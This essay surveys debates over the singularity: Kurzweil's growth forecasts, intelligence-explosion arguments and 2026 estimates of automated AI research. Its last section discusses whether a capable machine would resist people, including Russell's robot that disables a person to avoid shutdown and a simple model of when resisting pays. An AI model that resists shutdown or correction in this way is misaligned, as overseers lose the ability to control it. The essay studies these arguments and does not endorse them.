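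His own fits show that early data are a poor guide to where growth will stop. World population in the 20th century follows an S-curve that is already bending. When he fits the data since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also concluded that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but about nine in ten Americans now use it.

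Kurzweil had already accepted that each method follows an S-curve. He predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next. He counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, with slow periods between the steps. Four successful transitions are decent evidence that a fifth could happen, but they don't guarantee it, because somebody has to invent the next method.

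Modis has a stronger objection to the claim that all change has been accelerating since the beginning of the universe. Kurzweil's book relies on a chart of historical milestones that Modis had compiled, and Modis acknowledges that only 12 of his 15 lists were independent and that one consisted of his own guesses. An exponential fitted to the milestones implied a new milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. Modis also suggests that the acceleration could be an illusion, since people remember recent events better and think them more important. For example, someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list.

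### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the singularity would not come by 2045 because software would hold it back. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, but they expected it to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their reason that the more closely researchers study the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand. They called this the "complexity brake".

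Kurzweil's model can represent such a brake. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to only the square root of computing power, because each discovery is harder than the last. With constant spending, knowledge then grows with the square of time, far more slowly than exponentially. But if spending grows exponentially, knowledge eventually does too. The brake can therefore go unnoticed as long as investors keep increasing their spending at that pace.

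Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay. He said he wrote the book partly to answer the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. Against the second claim, he mainly argued that the brain's structure is repetitive. By his count, the cerebellum repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats another about a billion times. If he is right, researchers need to understand far fewer designs than there are neurons.

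Cannon (2011) gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. The roundworm is a discouraging example, since its complete wiring map has not been enough for a faithful simulation.

Cannon was right in a way he did not emphasise, because engineers built today's leading AI systems by something like Allen and Greaves's third route. They train large networks on huge amounts of data, with no detailed theory of the brain and only a partial theory of what the trained networks do. The complexity brake did not stop this work, so it is now a weak objection to forecasts of powerful AI. It is still a good objection to forecasts of mind uploading, because emulating a particular person requires reproducing that person's brain, and engineers cannot substitute an easier design.

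### The brain and the genome

Kurzweil also argued from genetics that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome has three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which he rounded to 800 million bytes. He thought compression would reduce this to 50 million bytes and that about half described the brain. Those 25 million bytes would correspond to about a million lines of code.

The biologist PZ Myers attacked this calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), arguing that the genome does not contain the design of the brain. It supplies molecular tools, and the brain forms as billions of cells interact with each other and their surroundings. One of his examples was the protein RHEB, which Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does through experiments on the other proteins it affects, and could not have worked this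 out from its sequence.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome and was only setting an upper limit on how much information the brain's design contains. He had also said that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, whereas Myers had reported that he said one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show that Microsoft Word must be simple, because more information is added after the chip leaves the factory, just as it is added to a brain after conception.

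A short description can be enough to specify a system that learns. The code for training a large AI model, for example, is tiny compared with the trained model. Kurzweil could therefore be right that a million lines of code would specify the innate design of a brain. But his estimate doesn't cover how long it would take to find the right million lines among all the possible programs of that length. It also leaves out whatever a brain has learned, which is the part an uploaded person would most want to keep.

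Myers's better objection was that Kurzweil claimed knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially without saying how much scientists already knew, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. Without those numbers, "exponential" could support a date 5 years away as easily as one 50 years away. Myers suspected Kurzweil of choosing dates far enough ahead that people would forget them.

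### Seven errors about AI

*The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an essay from October 2017 by Rodney Brooks, is about how people come to believe bad forecasts. Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and co-founded the robot maker iRobot. He thinks people:

- overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run;
- treat future technology as magic without limits;
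- see a machine do one task and credit it with the wider competence of a person who can do that task;
- forget that words such as "learning" mean different things for machines and people;
- assume that exponential growth will continue;
- imagine, as films do, that one new machine arrives in an otherwise unchanged world;
- expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

Brooks uses the iPod as an example of exponential growth that stopped. Its storage grew sixteenfold in five years, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At the same rate, an iPod would have had about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017. Engineers could have made larger drives, but customers did not need to carry that much music. Brooks does not reject the idea of exponential growth in general. MIT Technology Review lists a 2004 column he wrote about the many technologies besides computer chips that were improving exponentially.

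The first error on Brooks's list is to overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. That error is not an objection to Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 that people make it because they ignore exponential growth. Brooks admits that optimists and pessimists can each interpret the observation in their own way.

Brooks's complaint about magic is more useful. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not work out its limits and might suppose that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says that people who warn of powerful AI often tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be, and that this "is not an argument". His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who uses superintelligence to fill every gap in a forecast, including how a frozen brain could become a living person again.

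Brooks also wrote in 2017 that AI research seemed stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as 50 years earlier. That judgement now looks mistaken, but his point about deployment has held up better, especially for machines that must work in the physical world. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes him as saying that nearly all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people imagine. In January 2025, he denied that AI was about to replace human truck drivers, doctors or scientists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A new chatbot can reach millions of people through phones they already own, but a treatment for ageing would need clinical trials and robots would have to be manufactured.

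### When "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised how ethicists use such forecasts, whether they support or oppose using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. According to the physicist Richard Jones's summary in *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann objected that writers begin by saying certain consequences will follow if molecular nanotechnology is possible, then drop the "if" and discuss those consequences as though they needed attention now. Nordmann thought this wasteful because "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures".

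This criticism concerns how people argue and doesn't settle whether the technology will arrive. Anyone who weighs harms and benefits can reply that a terrible outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely, but they need to account for the probability of the "if" throughout the argument. The criticism applies much less to AI than it did in 2007, because many of the systems that worry people are already in use. It still applies to detailed debates about the rights of uploaded people or how to distribute the products of molecular assemblers.

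### Within the forecaster's lifetime

In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Shermer (2005) wrote that he is doubtful whenever people argue that "the Big Thing" will happen in their own lifetime. He added that believers in religious and secular utopias always count themselves among the chosen few. He was reviewing a book in which Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman recommended a regime including 250 supplements a day, so that readers could live until technology defeated ageing.

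Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits the pattern, as he would be 97 in 2045. However, many forecasts would fall within the forecaster's lifetime even without wishful thinking, since a 30-year-old can expect to live about another 50 years. Testing for wishful thinking properly requires checking whether the dates depend on how long each forecaster is likely to live.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran such a test in 2012, using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for people to place it just before the end of their own expected lives. The most common predictions, from experts and non-experts alike, were 15 to 25 years ahead. Both researchers came from circles that took the dangers of AI seriously, but their result was unflattering to forecasters. It counts against Shermer's explanation, at least for AI, and fits Myers's suspicion better, since someone who always predicts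 success in 20 years may never have to admit a mistake.

Nobody has done the same for predictions about ageing, where the wish to live long enough to benefit is a more obvious motive. Shermer himself estimated that human-like machine intelligence could be a century away and immortality at least a thousand years away, but he gave no calculation for either.

### Which forecasts have a curve behind them

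Kurzweil's law does best in computing. The computing used for AI and the main indices of AI capability both kept growing through 2025 and 2026. Modis had expected people to stop wanting more computing power, much as they stopped wanting faster cars, but so far AI has increased demand. This record supports forecasts of further progress over the next few years, but it cannot rule out a ceiling at ten times today's level, for the reason the logistic example gives. Part of the growth also comes from companies spending more, which they cannot do faster than the economy grows forever. Kurzweil's curve excludes this effect because it shows how much computing a fixed sum buys.

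Ageing research has no comparable curve. The longest verified human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122, slightly above the maximum of 120 that Shermer gave. In drug research generally, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new medicines approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. AI may help chemists find promising drugs sooner, but testing whether a drug makes people live longer would still take many years, because researchers would have to wait for the participants to age.

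Medical nanotechnology is even harder to extrapolate. Linden (2011), a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by the late 2020s nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and create a fully immersive virtual reality. Doctors do use tiny particles to carry drugs, but these do not steer themselves or communicate with a computer, so we can infer little from improvements in them about when nanobots will arrive. Jones explained in *Soft Machines* (2004) why shrunken versions of ordinary machines are unlikely to work inside the body. At that scale, water molecules constantly knock the parts about and surfaces tend to stick together. The machines inside cells cope with these conditions, but they are soft and flexible, unlike the rigid gears and arms in Drexler's designs. Jones's objection therefore counts against a particular kind of nanobot, and against the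 idea that progress in computer chips will automatically carry over to medicine.

Brain emulation has far fewer data points than Kurzweil's 49 computers. Biologists had mapped the worm's 302 neurons by the mid-1980s, and by 2024 researchers had mapped a fly's brain with more than 125,000. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled about every four and a half years. At that pace, a map of all 100 billion neurons in Kurzweil's estimate of the human brain would be finished around 2110, and a map is only the first step towards an emulation. But almost any curve can fit two points, and one better microscope could bring the date forward by decades.

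## Can machines become vastly more intelligent than people, and quickly?

Unlike Kurzweil's forecasts, I. J. Good's argument doesn't depend on extending existing trends. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this implicitly assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building the next.

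Even if it does repeat, "unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion requires the improvements to stay large. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor builds one 5% more capable, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

### Chalmers's three premises

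David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at about the human level of intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

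There will therefore be AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. The first premise now looks less bold than it did in 2010. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recall in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that human-level AI was "far-fetched speculation" only a decade ago.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can refine or run on a larger computer. For the third, he relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognises that this thesis could fail if returns diminish, and most of the later debate is about that possibility.

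By "soon", Chalmers meant within decades. Others expected something much faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". The researcher Tom Davidson's forecast lies in between. According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, his median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Evidence against a takeoff in days therefore does not necessarily count against Chalmers's claim.

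### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denied in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that there is a single scale on which machines could overtake people. Every animal and machine has its own mixture of abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also saw no evidence that any of these abilities can grow without limit. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker similarly rejected the idea of intelligence as a kind of elixir that solves any problem if there is enough of it. People gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, he argued, and a faster computer cannot skip the tests. (Whether such a machine would want power is a separate question, on which Pinker is also sceptical.)

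Machines could outclass people even though intelligence has no single scale. Athletic ability is not one quantity either, but an Olympic decathlete would beat most people in all ten events. Chalmers's argument also works without a general measure of intelligence. It requires only some ability, perhaps skill at AI research, that helps a machine build successors with more of the same ability and that tends to bring other important abilities with it.

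Kelly's objection still matters for what happens next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, especially where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and much of mathematics. An AI system might then solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier fields. But it could also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would quickly improve the broad abilities too.

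In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) revive the objection in another form. They think the idea of a single enormous mind bootstrapping itself is almost certainly wrong, and expect future intelligence to be plural and social. This is a reason to doubt Good's picture of a lone machine, but a large society of cooperating AI systems could also improve very quickly.

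### Bodies, books and experiments

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind cannot become vastly more intelligent on its own. Intelligence always suits a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Most of what people can do also depends on the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. Chollet added that self-improving systems already exist without runaway growth. Science is one example, because each discovery helps with the next, but in his view its progress is roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

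Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved for life on the savannah and people still reached the Moon, so adaptation to one environment does not rule out success in a very different one. The point about books is also weaker for current AI systems, which are trained on much of what people have written. Chollet's comparison with science is more serious, but scientists have had the same kind of brain throughout, and their discoveries did not automatically create more scientists. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would use their research to improve their own abilities.

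Experiments are harder to speed up. Luuk, of the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but every test takes a fixed time, so an agent that finds the best available hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when each test took a hundredth as long.

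The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, since no agent can choose better than perfectly. A real researcher might also design a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once. The simulation still helps show where slow experiments matter. Slow experiments would delay a machine that needed new drugs or molecular assemblers but, as Luuk acknowledges, they would hinder software improvements much less.

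The science fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a different objection in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Nobody knows how a person with a given IQ could create someone with a higher one, so he saw no reason to assume that machines could do the equivalent. His example was a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can make itself faster by translating its own source code. But the faster version produces the same translations, so repeating the process achieves nothing. Chiang thought self-reinforcing improvement happens in whole civilisations, where many people build on each other's inventions.

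The compiler stops improving because it cannot come up with new ideas. AI systems can propose changes to a training method, run the experiment and keep what works, so the analogy fits them poorly. Chiang's point about civilisations is better, but proponents can use it too. According to GovAI's summary (2026) of a paper on automated AI research, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. That would be closer to a civilisation than to Chiang's solitary genius, provided the copies did not all have the same ideas.

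Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks forecasters keep underestimating how hard AI is. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she identified four fallacies. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and that whatever is easy for a person will be easy for a machine. They describe programs with words such as "understand", an error Brooks also lists. Finally, they assume that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, although human thought may depend on having a body and emotions.

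The first fallacy has become less of a problem for proponents, because a single language model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions. The second may even support their case, because abstract reasoning has long been easier for machines than walking across a cluttered room, so they might automate AI research before housework. Mitchell mainly warns against predicting early dates and, as her title suggests, does not claim that human-level AI is impossible.

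### How growth depends on returns

A simple equation shows what most of the remaining disagreement is about. Let I be a machine's intelligence relative to its starting level, and let t be time in years:

dI/dt = c × I^r

The constant c sets the initial speed. The exponent r determines how much an increase in intelligence speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the rate of improvement. If r is 0.5, doubling the intelligence raises the rate by only 41%. When I starts at 1, the solution is:

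I(t) = (1 + (1 − r)ct)^(1/(1 − r)), or e^(ct) if r is exactly 1

With c set at 1 per year, this gives:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

A small difference in r has a very large effect by the fifth year. After one year, however, the three results are so close that it would be hard to tell which kind of growth was occurring. The same problem arises in distinguishing exponentials from S-curves.

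Many claims by critics and proponents amount to different values of r. Chollet's linear progress corresponds to an r of 0, which gives a level of only 6 after five years. Chalmers's proportionality thesis suggests an r of 1 if each generation of machines takes equally long to build. The most dramatic forecasts need an r above 1. Kelly instead doubts that I measures anything. Disputes about speed also involve c. If c were 0.1 instead of 1, everything in the table would take ten times as long.

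Ord treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop applying before intelligence becomes infinite, though perhaps only after an enormous increase. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if intelligence, I, improves at a rate of I × log I, it grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Ord thinks that modellers have neglected how long each round of self-improvement takes. Suppose that each machine is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes a year, machines are 32 times as capable after five years. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Capability can therefore grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model now takes weeks or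 months, and a superintelligence could shorten this, but presumably not without limit.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argued that proponents of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. He wrote that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Progress gets harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. For example, maintaining Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at whichever step is slowest, and chips will eventually reach physical limits. Even when computing power has grown exponentially, performance at tasks such as chess has often improved only linearly.

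Proponents can accept that ideas get harder to find and still expect an explosion. Ord explains why, using an equation that economists apply to research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this case A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and reflects ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

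Thorstad's chip example is less discouraging when seen this way. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of research effort accompanied nearly five doublings of the transistor count. If AI software gave similar returns, and extra AI researchers were as useful as extra people, λ would be about five times β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much lower return for AI software, about one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Thorstad is therefore right that the claim of an explosion needs evidence, but diminishing returns alone do not rule one out.

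A shortage of computing power could also prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu explain that the loop of AI improving AI stalls if research labour and computing are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other. If good ideas can substitute for large experiments, the loop may continue. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate which is true of AI companies, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

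### One machine or a whole economy?

Robin Hanson expects AI to bring very rapid growth, but not through a single machine that suddenly outgrows everyone else. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he noted that economic growth accelerated sharply after the invention of farming and again with industry. A third jump of similar size could make the world economy double every month or so. That same year, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. Hanson thought progress consists mainly of many small innovations by many firms, which copy and trade with each other. Yudkowsky replied that small changes to an ape's brain had let one species dominate all the others. Hanson attributes much of that dominance to culture, which let people share innovations.

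Suppose two companies both follow the growth equation with c at 1, but one is three months behind. If r is 0.5, the leader is 19% ahead after a year and only 8% ahead after four and a half years. If r is 1, it stays 28% ahead. If r is 1.2, its lead grows from 35% after a year to more than 650% after four and a half. Hanson's view is therefore much more plausible if returns diminish. His point about copying matters even if they do not, because a follower that can steal, buy or imitate the leader's improvements does not have to repeat all the work.

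### Measurements from AI companies

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as faster and faster progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

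They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third quantity at 6.5, the number of index points typically gained from a 2.7-fold increase in training computation. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

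To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues looked at progress since February 2025. Claude models had gained 16 points by the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. That is a compound productivity gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham's team considers it very likely to be too high.

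The result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. If this is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth raises the threshold to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to programmers. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last nine points instead of all 16, it would have been roughly enough to make the loop self-sustaining. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

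Passing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion, since the returns can change. For example, training a model might involve two processes that use equal amounts of computation, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

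More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, as measured by its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible because even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, staff would still have to do the other 74%, so the whole could go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90%.

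These measures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models led, and its staff judged their own productivity. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre for technology policy, says evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company may want investors to think its systems are powerful, or regulators to think they are under control, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up its work but says full self-improvement "is not inevitable".

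Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others gave a stronger warning on 28 September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they argue that automated research might soon compress years of progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026), they acknowledge that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent an explosion. Their paper does not contradict Cunningham's estimate from two weeks earlier, because Cunningham's team asked how strong the loop is now, while Hinton and his co-authors are mainly concerned with what happens once AI can do nearly all the research.

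*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) analyses this transition mathematically. Research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth in effective computing power as AI improves, and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. An explosion occurs if the slower process, after a deduction for duplicated work, outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The analysis gives researchers a better idea of which quantities to measure, but doesn't supply values for them.

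Some people who work on AI expect the obstacles to prevent runaway self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He expects more repetition and waste as companies add more agents and computing power. His forecast implies a low r, though he also expects AI to destabilise society within a few years.

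### Fast inventions and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how much would change outside the laboratory if research sped up. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption by businesses and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term does not mean unimportant. Electric motors took around 40 years to transform factory productivity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, especially where mistakes could kill people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can decide how much power to give a machine.

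Surveys so far support the view that AI is being adopted slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else has it, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not necessarily delay the explosion.

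*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* answers that companies cannot avoid the outside world by using their models internally, because they have strong incentives to sell them and get businesses to adopt them. Sales help pay for the next generation of chips. Local opposition can also delay data centres, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Slow adoption will slow self-improvement if it needs ever more computing power. But if better software is enough, a company could have a vastly more capable system before most of its customers had learned to use the previous one.

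## Would a very capable machine act against people?

Steven Pinker thinks a very capable machine would probably have no reason to oppose anyone, which would give the company that built it less to fear from it. He argued this in a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), adapted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, and again in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019).

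### Pinker's case

Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because their brains evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A designed machine has no such history, so it could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes an earlier comment in which he said such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

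Pinker treats accidents separately. Proponents imagine a machine that takes its goal literally and ignores everything else. It floods a town because it was told to control the water level behind a dam, or uses people as raw material because it was told to make paper clips. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because the designers would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would also have to know how to rewire brains but not how to work out what its instructions meant. He thinks intelligence itself includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends.

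Pinker also trusts engineers and institutions. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accidents. He argues that a hostile machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need a factory, a power supply and materials from all over the world.

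The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, so the drive seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They argued that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not evolve. They concluded that even in the worst case, a war between robot armies, humans would still command the robots.

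The contrast between AI and evolved animals is weaker than these critics suggest. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether AI escapes natural selection. Companies keep and build on the models that perform best, though this is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and breeders can select for obedience. A language model also learns from human writing, which is full of people seeking power and trying to stay alive, and it could pick up some of that behaviour without having evolved.

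### Why a machine might resist without wanting power

Bostrom argues that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence, without assuming that a machine would have an urge to dominate. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) sets out his argument as three theses: the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. The third depends on how fast a machine could improve itself, which is disputed.

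The critics mostly accept the orthogonality thesis. In Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate with Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns about AI, Pinker called it a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it" is nearly the same thesis. It implies that a clever machine need not want power, but also need not care about people. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it drives better.

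The main disagreement is over instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008, before Bostrom named it. Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He defended it in 2019 in an online exchange with LeCun, Zador and Yoshua Bengio, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off before it succeeds. The robot has a button that would disable that person, and its best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it. Russell stressed, in a passage that Parlons Futur also reproduces, that the robot needs "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct".

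LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself as soon as it had delivered the coffee. He thought nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards and a way to add more later. He also expected that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would beat it if the two had similar computing power.

A small extension of Russell's example shows how much of this the two sides could settle. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 to the machine. Let p be the chance that people switch it off early if it cooperates, and q the chance that they manage to do so even if it resists. Let c be whatever penalty its own objective attaches to resisting. The machine expects 1 − p from cooperating and 1 − q − c from resisting, so it resists if:

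p > q + c

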